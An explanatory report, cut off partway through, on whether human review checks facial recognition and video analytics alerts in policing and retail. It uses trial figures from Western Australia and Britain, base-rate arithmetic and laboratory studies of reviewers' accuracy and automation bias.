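# AI Video Analytics in Policing and Retail Surveillance: Does a Human in the Loop Limit Automated Decisions?

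## How video systems raise alerts and where people check them

Video analytics software searches camera footage for faces, objects or behaviour that its operator has set it to find. When something meets its criteria, it sends staff an alert. Police forces use it to pick wanted people out of a crowd, schools use it to spot guns, and shops use it to recognise people they have banned or to detect a hand moving from a shelf to a pocket. Police cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces there were comparing passers-by with lists of wanted people.

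Operators usually say that the software only suggests and a person decides. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, says in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), "The police never rely solely on a machine". How much that assurance is worth depends on what the reviewer sees, how often they reject the software's suggestions, and what happens to a member of the public when the reviewer accepts a wrong one.

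### From a face to an alert

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of face images. The software turns each watchlist image into a template, a string of numbers that describes the features of the face. When it detects a face in the camera feed, it makes a template of that face, compares it with the templates on the list, and produces a similarity score, a number that rates how alike two faces are. If a score clears the match threshold, a value the police chose beforehand, the system raises an alert and shows an officer the camera image and the watchlist image. If no score clears it, the software blurs the face and deletes its template.

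POST describes thresholds as numbers between 0 and 1 and gives 0.6 as the setting in some British police systems. A score expresses how closely two pictures resemble each other on one product's own scale, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that they show the same person. The College of Policing, which writes guidance for forces in England and Wales, notes in its *Terminology* that templates are proprietary to each algorithm, so a force that changes its software has to make new templates from the original images.

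When police lower the threshold, the system produces more alerts, including more wrong ones, but misses fewer wanted people. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, an independent British testing body, measured the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The Home Office guide reports that, at those forces' settings, the system had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, with 10,000 images on the list, at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not on it. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity at those settings.

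The length of the list also matters, because the software compares every passer-by with every entry and each comparison could produce an error. If errors were spread evenly across comparisons, a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 passers-by for a list of 10,000 would mean 1 error in 60 million comparisons. With a list of 2,000, the software would then wrongly flag about 1 passer-by in 30,000. This is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster on people who look alike.

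In retrospective facial recognition, police take a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell, and search a database for similar faces after the event. In Britain that is usually the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records by POST's count. The search returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, called a candidate list. A trained operator decides whether any of them is a match and passes the result to an investigating officer. British forces ran 252,798 such searches in 2024.

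In a live deployment, the software proposes one name and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, usually with the person still in view. A reviewer working from a candidate list may have many people to compare, of whom at most one is right, and none is right if the person in the picture is not in the database. According to the Home Office guide, the Police National Database algorithm found the correct match in 99% of searches where there was one to find. That figure does not cover searches where there was no correct match, in which the reviewer should reject every candidate.

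### Objects and behaviour

Gun-detection software searches each video frame for regions that resemble a gun, without using a watchlist or identifying anyone. Its developers train it on many labelled pictures of weapons and harmless objects. It gives each matching region a confidence score and raises an alert if the score is above a set threshold. A false alert mistakes an object such as an umbrella or a phone for a gun, but any response is directed at the person carrying it. A reviewer can often identify the object in a sharp image, but has the same difficulty as the software when the image is dark or blurred.

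Behaviour detection needs a sequence of frames. The software typically tracks the position of a body and its limbs over time and compares the movement with a pattern. The pattern for a fall is a body that drops from upright to horizontal and stays there, and the pattern for a suspected theft may be a hand that goes to a shelf and then to a pocket. The system can detect these movements, but not whether the person is ill or has just sat down, or whether the pocket holds stolen goods or the customer's own phone. The clip may not show this either, so the person who checks a behaviour alert may need to go and look, or ask.

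### One system, two error rates

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia set up cameras on or near marked vehicles 100 times, at 43 locations. They compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, which they call an alert list. Early in the trial, AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* reported that the list held 8,000 people with an outstanding arrest warrant or a child sex conviction. The Western Australia Police Force's own page, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, gives final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 122 arrests and 9 incorrect alerts. It lists the incorrect alerts as an error rate of 0.00065%.

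That percentage is the nine false alerts divided by all the faces. Dividing them by the total number of alerts gives 3.1%. Both calculations are correct. Someone walking past the van had roughly a 1 in 153,000 chance of setting off a false alert, while an officer who received an alert had about a 1 in 32 chance of being sent after the wrong person. The same gap existed at three months, when Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported the force's interim count of 8 incorrect alerts.

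The table sets the two stages of that trial beside two British deployments. The percentages of alerts are arithmetic from the published counts.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as share of faces | False alerts as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, all five months | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
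| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3 million (implied by the rate) | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | under 0.0002% | 100% |

The last row of the table covers British Transport Police. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the force ran 18 sessions at some of London's busiest railway stations, using the same NEC algorithm as the Australians, and got a single alert, which was false. This is the best result in the table when measured per face, but the worst possible when measured per alert.

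The reason is the number of listed people who walked past. Three quantities fix the share of alerts that are false:

- p, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist;
- t, the chance that the system raises an alert when a listed person passes;
- f, the chance that it raises an alert when an unlisted person passes.

Correct alerts then come to p × t per passer-by and false alerts to (1 − p) × f, so that

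```
false share of alerts = (1 − p) × f / [ (1 − p) × f + p × t ]
```

With the same software and settings, the share of alerts that are false rises when fewer of the people walking past are on the list. In the National Physical Laboratory's figures, t is 0.89 and f is at worst 1 in 6,000. At those rates, if 100,000 people walk past and 100 of them are on the list, the system should raise about 89 correct alerts and 17 false ones, so 16% of alerts are false. If only ten are on the list, there are still about 17 false alerts but only nine correct ones, and the false share is 65%. If only one is on the list, it is 95%.

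The formula applies equally to guns. In a school where nobody ever brings a weapon, every gun alert is false, however good the detector.

Deployments differ in p more than their operators' headline rates suggest. Western Australia's cameras raised one alert per 4,700 faces over the whole trial, but at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, they raised 15 from 223,749 faces, or about one in 15,000. The force gives no separate count of false alerts at the show. At the trial's average false-alert rate per face, a crowd that size would produce one or two, about a tenth of the show's alerts, compared with about a thirtieth over the whole trial.

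British Transport Police said they had begun with a more limited watchlist, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026), a Russian account of the Guardian's reporting. Fraser Sampson similarly remarked, in *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*, that the low number of alerts in Australia reflected the make-up of the watchlists more than the technology. Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, is now a director of Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops. He therefore has a commercial interest in the technology's reputation, but the arithmetic supports him on this point.

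Both t and f are hard to measure on the street. The system doesn't record the listed people it misses, so some forces put their own staff on a separate "blue watchlist", send them through the crowd and count how many it catches. A false alert is counted as false only if someone finds out that it was. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, both true and false. In the city centre on 12 December 2025, the force logged 15 alerts from 40,766 faces, 13 as confirmed true and two as true but unconfirmed. It recorded outcomes for 13. If nobody spoke to the people behind the other two, those alerts were classed as true only because whoever looked at the screen thought they were.

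Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports a different way of measuring errors, proposed by Bill Rowlings, chief executive of the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia. He argued that nobody would know the real error rate until the 122 arrested people had been to court, and that if half escaped conviction the rate would be 50%. Court outcomes are a fair way to question the arrests, but they don't measure how accurately the camera identifies people. A court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, and a conviction rate would leave out the nine people who set off false alerts, since police arrested none of them.

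### Where a person can step in

People can correct the system at four points, and each gives them different information.

The earliest check comes before the cameras are on, when someone decides whose face goes on the watchlist. In Western Australia, an officer of at least superintendent rank has to approve the categories of people on the list. Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) requires extra authorisation for children under 14 and requires staff to compile the list no more than 24 hours before a deployment where practicable. British Transport Police, in their *LFR policy* (2026), justify their list by the railway offending records of the people on it, and they initially left missing people off. Errors in the watchlist are hard to catch later. If a court has cancelled a warrant but the police database has not been updated, a stop will be a mistake even if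 the face match is correct.

A reviewer then checks the alert by comparing the camera image with the watchlist image, and may also weigh the similarity score, the lighting and the angle. People usually mean this step when they refer to a human in the loop, an arrangement in which the system's output has no effect until a person approves it. The Western Australian assessment requires both a trained operator and the officer who will approach the person to confirm the match, and it claims that this "prevents automated decision-making". Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) likewise states that there are no automated decisions and that officers treat alerts as lines of enquiry. Whether a court or regulator would accept such a claim depends on legal definitions.

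This check is weak because the reviewer has little information that the software didn't have. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that a second look at the same photographs does not become independent evidence just because a human does it. An innocent lookalike resembles the wanted person to both the software and the reviewer. Corroborating evidence would help if it links the person to an offence and does not come from the face match.

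Reviewers may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and look less hard for evidence against it. The Western Australian force says its post-deployment reviews should look for this bias. How accurate reviewers are and how much a machine's answer sways them are questions for experiments, but the figures above show how the habit could form, because an officer who approved all 292 alerts without looking would have been right 283 times.

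An officer at the scene can learn things that no image shows, because the person can give a name, show a document or explain a family resemblance. British Transport Police have an officer compare the camera image with the person in front of them before deciding whether to speak to them. The Western Australian police force tells the public that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. In a shop, the alert may go to an employee who has been instructed to ask the customer to leave, which gives the employee much less opportunity to find out who the customer is.

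A later complaint is the last chance to check an alert. It can bring compensation or a correction to the list, but only after the stop or ejection has happened. The person must first realise that a machine picked them out, and the complaint also needs records. The Western Australian force keeps details of alerts when an investigation or complaint requires them. British Transport Police delete alert images within 24 hours, according to Biometric Update, and keep ordinary station footage for 31 days. Quick deletion protects the flagged person's privacy, but the image behind the alert may be gone if they complain a week later.

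### Judging a check by its results

The existence of a reviewer says little about whether the review does anything. Overall accuracy says little either, since a reviewer who approves everything scores 97% on the Western Australian alerts, and one who catches half the false alerts without losing a correct one scores about 98.5%. Only about a point and a half separates the two, though the second reviewer spares half the people whom the system wrongly flagged and the first spares none. A useful test has three parts:

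1. What share of false alerts does the reviewer stop?
2. What share of correct alerts does the reviewer wrongly reject?
3. What happens to the people whose false alert gets through?

The second part is needed because a reviewer could stop every false alert by rejecting all alerts, including the correct ones. The third is needed because letting through one in ten false alerts is much more serious when the result is a night in a cell than when it is a short conversation.

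Few operators publish enough to answer all three questions. The Home Office comes close in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a table with separate columns for incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions. The difference between the two columns is the number of incorrect alerts that reviewers stopped. But in one session that month at the port of Holyhead, the cameras scanned 450 faces and raised only one alert, which was correct, so the reviewer had no errors to catch.

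Commissioner Col Blanch told reporters about the nine false alerts in Western Australia's trial, "No one was arrested. No one made a complaint." Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), quoting him from the Guardian, reports that he also said each alert led to an interaction in which officers asked the person questions. By his account, the check at the screen stopped none of the nine, and the conversation in the street stopped all of them short of arrest. The force says officers approach the individual "to verify the alert before taking appropriate action", so the approach is part of the check, but it is also already a consequence for the person approached.

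The force has published nothing about correct alerts that officers wrongly rejected. It counts 283 alerts as correct, while its arrests, encounters with registered sex offenders and welfare checks add up to 278. These categories may overlap, so more than five correct alerts could lack a reported outcome. For those alerts, there is no way to tell whether officers wrongly rejected the match or the person slipped away in the crowd.

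The people whose false alerts got through answered questions and left. Blanch compared this with what officers would do if a member of the public pointed out a suspect. Sarah Schwartz, legal director of the Human Rights Law Centre in Melbourne, replied in effect that the harm starts before arrest. Infobae quotes her as saying that each wrong match is a real person whom police may stop, question or investigate because an algorithm made a mistake.

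## Experiments on people who check face matches

In a laboratory, researchers know which pairs of photographs show the same person, so they can count how many wrong matches a reviewer accepts and how many correct ones the reviewer rejects. People are very good at matching faces they know but much worse with strangers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) puts the average person's error rate on standard tests at 10% to 30%, though a few people make almost no mistakes and others barely do better than guessing.

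In some of those tests, researchers picked the lookalikes by eye. People who review alerts have a different task, because they see only pairs that software has already scored as alike.

### False matches from commercial software

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, built a test from false matches, which are pairs of different people whose similarity score clears the match threshold. To find them, they ran four commercial face recognition algorithms on photographs of 2,087 people, making nearly nine million comparisons in all. They defined each threshold by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the algorithm wrongly reports as a match, and sorted these pairs into bands by threshold. The loosest band held pairs that count as matches at a rate of 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 10,000, and the strictest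 held pairs that still count as matches at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million.

For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each of three bands. They added three true pairs, the lowest-scoring pairs of photographs of the same person that still cleared the 1-in-a-million threshold. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, without a time limit. They used a seven-point scale from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. The researchers did not tell volunteers what the algorithm had concluded. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the work.

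| Threshold band | False matches accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The percentages in the middle row are arithmetic from the other two columns. "Not sure" counted as "different".

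At the strictest setting, reviewers' detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, and their error rate, the share of false matches they let through, more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection rates "dropped by more than half", which their own figures don't support. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they give the detection rate at that setting as about 80%.

The pattern makes sense because a strict threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves the pairs who really do look alike, so the reviewer gets fewer false matches but harder ones. A strict threshold still lets fewer false matches through overall. In a million comparisons between different people, software set at 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who err at the rates in the table would pass nearly 90 of them. At 1 in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers would pass about two.

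Volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true pairs. Every true pair scored higher than all nine false matches shown with it, so a threshold of 1 in a million would have sorted all 12 pairs correctly. The design may explain some of the volunteers' reluctance to answer "same", since nine of the 12 pairs showed different people and they may have got used to answering "different".

The four algorithms were about equally accurate on their own, but reviewers found some algorithms' mistakes harder to spot than others'. Reviewers accepted about 17% of the strictest false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth, as calculated from the published d' and c values. A police force or shop that buys software based on its accuracy scores could not tell from those scores how often reviewers would miss the software's mistakes.

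### Sensitivity and criterion

The last two columns of the table come from signal detection theory, which measures how readily someone says yes separately from how well they can tell two things apart. The theory assumes that each pair of photographs looks alike to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer answers "same" whenever the likeness exceeds their own cut-off. Photographs of the same person tend to look more alike than photographs of different people, but the two sets overlap.

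Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impression from true pairs and the average impression from false ones, in standard deviations. A d' of zero means that the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those two averages. At zero the reviewer leans neither way, and a positive value means a lean towards "different". If H is the share of true pairs that reviewers accept and F the share of false matches that they accept, then

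```
d' = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2
```

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). In the loosest band H is 67% and F is 8.5%, so z(H) is 0.44, z(F) is −1.37, d' is 1.81 and c is about 0.46. In the strictest band F rises to 21% and z(F) to about −0.80, which brings d' down to 1.24 and c to 0.18.

The formula for c can explain its fall on the hardest pairs without any change in the reviewers' standard. When false matches look more alike, the midpoint between the two averages moves up, so c falls even if the reviewer's cut-off stays the same. Edakoth and colleagues instead take the fall to mean that reviewers applied a less cautious standard to these pairs. That is doubtful, because the pairs came in random order and nothing on the screen marked the band, so a reviewer could hardly have chosen a different standard for each band.

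Telling reviewers to be more careful shifts their criterion, so they reject more false alerts but also more correct ones. Reducing both errors requires higher sensitivity.

### Laboratory error rates on a police trial

In its first three months, the Western Australian trial produced 201 correct alerts and 8 false ones. If reviewers with the strictest band's error rates had checked them all, they would have accepted 21% of the false alerts, or about 2, and spared the other six people a needless stop. They would also have rejected 33% of the correct alerts, so about 66 wanted people would not have been stopped.

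Officers wouldn't tolerate that for long and would probably start to accept more alerts. Under the formulas, reviewers with the same sensitivity would have to move their criterion from 0.18 to about −1.0 to lose only 5% of the correct alerts, or about 10. They would then accept roughly 66% of false alerts, or 5 of the 8.

These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, and the task was harder than real police work in some ways and easier in others. Edakoth and colleagues used the hardest true and false pairs they could find at each setting, so ordinary alerts should be easier to judge. But their photographs had even light, plain backgrounds and faces looking straight at the camera, which a street camera can't provide. Their volunteers had no training and didn't know the software's result, whereas an officer looking at an alert knows it.

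The thresholds differ too. The British test figures in the previous section work out to very roughly one error per 60 million comparisons, which is much stricter than this experiment's limit of one in a million. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse on false matches above that limit, but their photo collection was of limited use for finding such pairs, and they left those pairs out of the test.

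### Picking a face from a candidate list

Reviewers of retrospective searches must compare one face with several. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on that task with real passport photographs. The Australian Passport Office searches its database for each new applicant's face to catch people who already hold a passport under another name, and staff check the candidate list. The researchers ran the same kind of search and showed participants the applicant's photograph with eight candidates. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked candidate with an older photograph of the applicant.

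In the first experiment, 36 students got 45% of the lists right for adult faces and 39% for children's. The second compared 48 students and members of the public with 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job. Each person had 18 seconds per list. The untrained group scored 47.6% and the officers 48.1%. Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% without catching any fraud.

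Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, scored 69.1%. They missed the applicant about as often as everyone else. Their advantage came from picking the wrong person less often, which is the error that matters for an innocent person on a candidate list.

Years in the job made no difference in either group of staff. Individual scores ran from 20% to 85%.

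In a benchmark test, the software put the right face among its top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues therefore suggested halving benchmark scores to estimate how accurate software and reviewer are together. That rule holds only for conditions like theirs, where a third of the faces were children's and the two photographs of each adult were nearly ten years apart on average. Both the software and the faces in police searches are different now. But the reviewer's task is still difficult because a search of more than a million faces turns up strangers who look remarkably like the person in the picture, and a larger database turns up closer lookalikes.

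### Seeing the machine's answer first

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed reviewers the software's verdict, which neither of those studies did. They had airport passport gates in mind. Students compared 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. Each pair had a label beside it reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest.

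In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 students to ignore the labels, but the students still followed them to some extent. When a pair showed two different people, students were right 69% of the time with the correct label and 61% with the label "same". In the second experiment, the researchers told another 30 students that most labels were right but some were wrong, and that they should check each pair carefully. An operator might give its staff similar instructions. The labels had a larger effect in this experiment. Accuracy on pairs of different people was 70% with the correct label and 48% with the wrong one. It was 69% with an unresolved label, so almost all of the difference came from the wrong label lowering accuracy.

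Each student saw only three mislabelled pairs of different people, so the 48% comes from 90 answers. Studies have replicated the direction of the effect more consistently than its exact size.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found a smaller shift in a larger group. Each of the 343 volunteers received 12 pairs of faces on paper. Some saw no labels. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and read that either a computer or a human had made the decision. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels did not indicate whether the faces actually matched.

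| What volunteers saw | False pairs accepted | True pairs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that people might be looking at the labels instead of the faces, which should have made volunteers worse at telling faces apart. Howard and colleagues found no reliable change in d', which measures that ability. But the labels did shift the criterion, the threshold for calling two faces a match. For undecided people, the shift was about one step on the seven-point scale, so "I am not sure" could become "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". It made no difference whether volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a human, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgement.

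An alert always amounts to the label "same person", so the closest comparison for a police or shop reviewer is between the first two rows, where the share of false pairs accepted rose from 19% to 25%. That six-point gap is less certain than the gap between the two labels, because the two figures' error ranges overlap slightly. The bias weakened the check, but on either measure most volunteers still rejected most false pairs.

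In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) compared volunteers' ratings of faces with and without masks. They found that the algorithm's decision influenced the ratings more when masks hid part of the face.

### People paired with an accurate system

People working with a nearly perfect face matching system are not nearly perfect themselves, because they don't simply follow its decisions. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people the decisions of a simulated system, modelled on a real algorithm but with some errors added. People improved with its help but overruled many of its correct decisions. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face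 matching task* and found that, across all five experiments, people with the system's help consistently did worse than the system on its own.

Carragher and colleagues report that 101 of those participants got 75.8% of pairs right unaided and 85.0% with a system that was right on 82 of 84 pairs. With the system, they still made between 12 and 13 mistakes per person. At most two of these can have come from following the system, so on average each person must have overruled at least ten of its correct answers.

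People who said afterwards that they preferred a computer's help to a person's had improved by 12.9 percentage points when using the system, and the others by 5.6. In a further experiment with 160 people and a system that was 95% accurate, those who trusted automation more also improved more, and a few people got every pair right. Trust raises scores in such a test because the system is nearly always correct. But a reviewer of alerts is there to catch the system's errors, and more trust could raise the reviewer's overall score while letting more false alerts through.

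People who check matches on the street also have to work quickly. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered on their own, saw the decision of a system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Average accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answer to 78.9% on the final one. The system helped most when participants had only two seconds to look.

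Participants changed 1,513 wrong answers to match the system when it was right, and gave up 138 right answers when it was wrong. They were more likely to accept the system's errors when they were less sure of their own answers, switching after 33% of their guesses but only 6.7% of the answers they had called definite. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people in a hurry would accept more of the system's errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment included only two errors at each viewing time, too few to determine whether hurrying had this effect.

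### Rare errors and poor pictures

Three-quarters of the pairs in the 2026 experiment showed different people, but in a police deployment nearly all alerts may be correct. Reviewers who rarely see errors get worse at spotting them. White and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which people missed more impostors when impostors made up only 10% of the cases. They also cite an estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications was fraudulent.

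Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment most closely resembled working with a reliable system. Wrong labels appeared only in the final third of the session, and during the first third students were told after each answer whether they were right. On pairs of different people, accuracy was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one, compared with 22 points in the second experiment. The 39-point figure rests on one such pair per student, 30 answers in all, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that software can help people with rare mismatches but can also bias them, so an operator can't assume that the help will outweigh the bias.

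Poor image quality reduces accuracy more than any of the factors above. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to compare sharp police photographs with shrunken ones, and measured face size by the number of pixels between the pupils. At 10 pixels, people got 50.7% right, which is about chance. At 5 pixels, they got 35.9% right. Their confidence fell only slightly, averaging 77% at 10 pixels and 70.7% at 5. A forensic standards body quoted in the study says that face recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes.

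Specialists also lose their advantage when images are poor. Merino and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues with surveillance stills, in which trained experts scored 94% to 99% on the best images and 45% to 54% on the worst. A rule that rejects small or blurred faces before anyone compares them would protect people better than a second opinion on an unrecognisable face. Live systems lose little by applying such a rule, because the camera may get a better view of the same person a moment later. Investigators with a single bad still from a shop camera have no better picture to wait for and will be tempted to use the one they have.

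### What makes a reviewer better

Operators most readily mention training as a remedy, but the evidence for it is limited. Carragher and colleagues describe face matching ability as "rather resistant to improvement via training". Whether training helps depends on the method. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which novices improved after being told to compare particular facial features, and White and colleagues cite studies in which people improved when they were told whether each answer was right. White and colleagues also note that some recommended training methods had failed in tests.

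Feedback is hard to arrange on the street. An officer may find out within minutes whether an approved alert was correct, but usually never finds out about a rejected one because the person has gone. Feedback also had a drawback in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, where the labels were correct at that stage and students learned to rely on them. Training would be safer if it gave trainees known false matches from the software they will use, in roughly the proportions they will meet at work, and then measured both kinds of error.

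A police officer who approaches the person can compare the photograph with a live face, but may still misjudge the match. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a second test they did no better than students, and on a standard face matching task they did no better than the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training. Police can also question the person, which none of these experiments allowed.

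Choosing the right people looks more promising than training everyone. The spread from 20% to 85% among passport staff was far larger than any benefit from experience, and Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, later asked which staff the passport office should give the task to and how to select them. Specialist examiners would suit retrospective searches, because their skill shows most clearly when they have time and good images. They would have less of an advantage when checking people on the street. Only seven of them took part in the 2015 experiment, and they may have been good at the task before they took the job. A chain of shops could test applicants and send alerts to a small central team, but few shops could put a specialist at every door.

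Hiding the software's answer from a reviewer is difficult because the alert itself reveals that the software found a match. The operator could leave out the similarity score and any coloured "match" banner. It could also mix in pairs that the software had rejected, so that seeing a pair no longer implied a match. These pairs would also test the reviewer. White and colleagues proposed something similar, inserting known matches into candidate lists to measure errors at work. A central shop team could do this all day, but in a police van each rejected pair would take up seconds during which a wanted person may leave.

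Asking reviewers to decide before seeing the machine's answer isn't enough either. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues did this and still abandoned 138 correct answers. The first answer protects against bias only if it is final, or if someone other than the reviewer combines it with the machine's.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested that last arrangement with data from an existing face matching test. The 73 participants included 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, and each had rated 84 pairs of faces without help. The researchers put an algorithm's similarity scores on the same scale as the human ratings and averaged the two for each pair. They measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person is rated higher than a pair showing different people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

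The algorithm alone scored 0.947. Averaging its judgments with those of each of the 73 people in turn raised the mean score to 0.962, even though most of the people were less accurate than the algorithm. But 18 of the 73 pairings scored lower than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874. A person who scored up to 0.092 below the algorithm could still improve the result, because the two made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. A much weaker person mostly added noise. When the researchers kept only the pairings with people who scored no more than 0.092 below the algorithm, and used the algorithm alone in place of the rest, the mean rose to 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947.

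These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Phillips and colleagues chose the 0.092 limit because it worked best on the same 73 people. A second test, with 184 people and a different algorithm, gave a limit of 0.188, so an operator would have to work out the limit for its own staff and software. The first algorithm also dates from 2015, and fewer people would perform close enough to a stronger one to help.

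The method needs a record of each person's accuracy and ratings made before they know the machine's answer. A unit that handles retrospective searches could meet both conditions. A shop could more easily have two employees rate an alert separately, but the benefit depends on who they are. In the first test, random pairs of people scored 0.946 on average, as good as the algorithm, but many of those people were professional examiners. In the second, random pairs scored 0.874 and the algorithm 0.958. The selective version improves on indiscriminate averaging by excluding the weakest reviewers and leaving their decisions to the machine. An operator who has promised that a person checks every live alert cannot do this.

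## Live facial recognition in London: officers who decide whether to stop someone

London's Metropolitan Police promise that an officer will look at every live facial recognition alert before anyone approaches the person flagged. The force used the technology nearly 300 times between January and mid-October 2026 and publishes figures for each deployment. Those figures, along with earlier research and one well-documented mistake, give some idea of what the officer's check achieves.

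### From the watchlist to the street

The Metropolitan Police's current policy dates from September 2024 and allows live facial recognition for three purposes, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case about the policy. Police may use the technology at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and infrastructure, or when intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be at a certain place. They mostly use it at crime hotspots. Only 15 of the deployments in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) had another purpose, and those were at events such as football matches and the Notting Hill Carnival.

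Staff compile the watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment and delete it afterwards, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports. In 2026 the watchlist usually held between 17,000 and 18,700 faces. Some of these people are wanted by the police or courts. Others, such as registered sex offenders, are free but must obey court-imposed conditions. Every deployment had a minimum match threshold of 0.64, slightly stricter than the 0.6 that POST gives for some British systems.

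A trained operator watches the camera feed as people pass. When the software raises an alert, an officer compares the camera image with the watchlist image and decides whether they match, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*. Police call this adjudication. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, which borrows its terms from the police, gives the task to an "engagement officer", with help from the operator if needed. In a Metropolitan Police leaflet, too, an officer at the scene decides whether to speak to the person.

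The officer's time to decide depends on how fast the person is walking. At an ordinary pace, someone covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, which may be enough to disappear in a crowd. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reported that the system raised four alerts there in 2022, and that officers arrested three people but couldn't find the fourth. An officer who is unsure about a match therefore has a good reason to stop the person first and check afterwards.

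### The "presumption to intervene"

Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials and published the first independent review of them in July 2019. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, their main finding about the human check was a "presumption to intervene". Officers tended to act on the system's results and approach the people it had picked out, even when those people did not match the watchlist.

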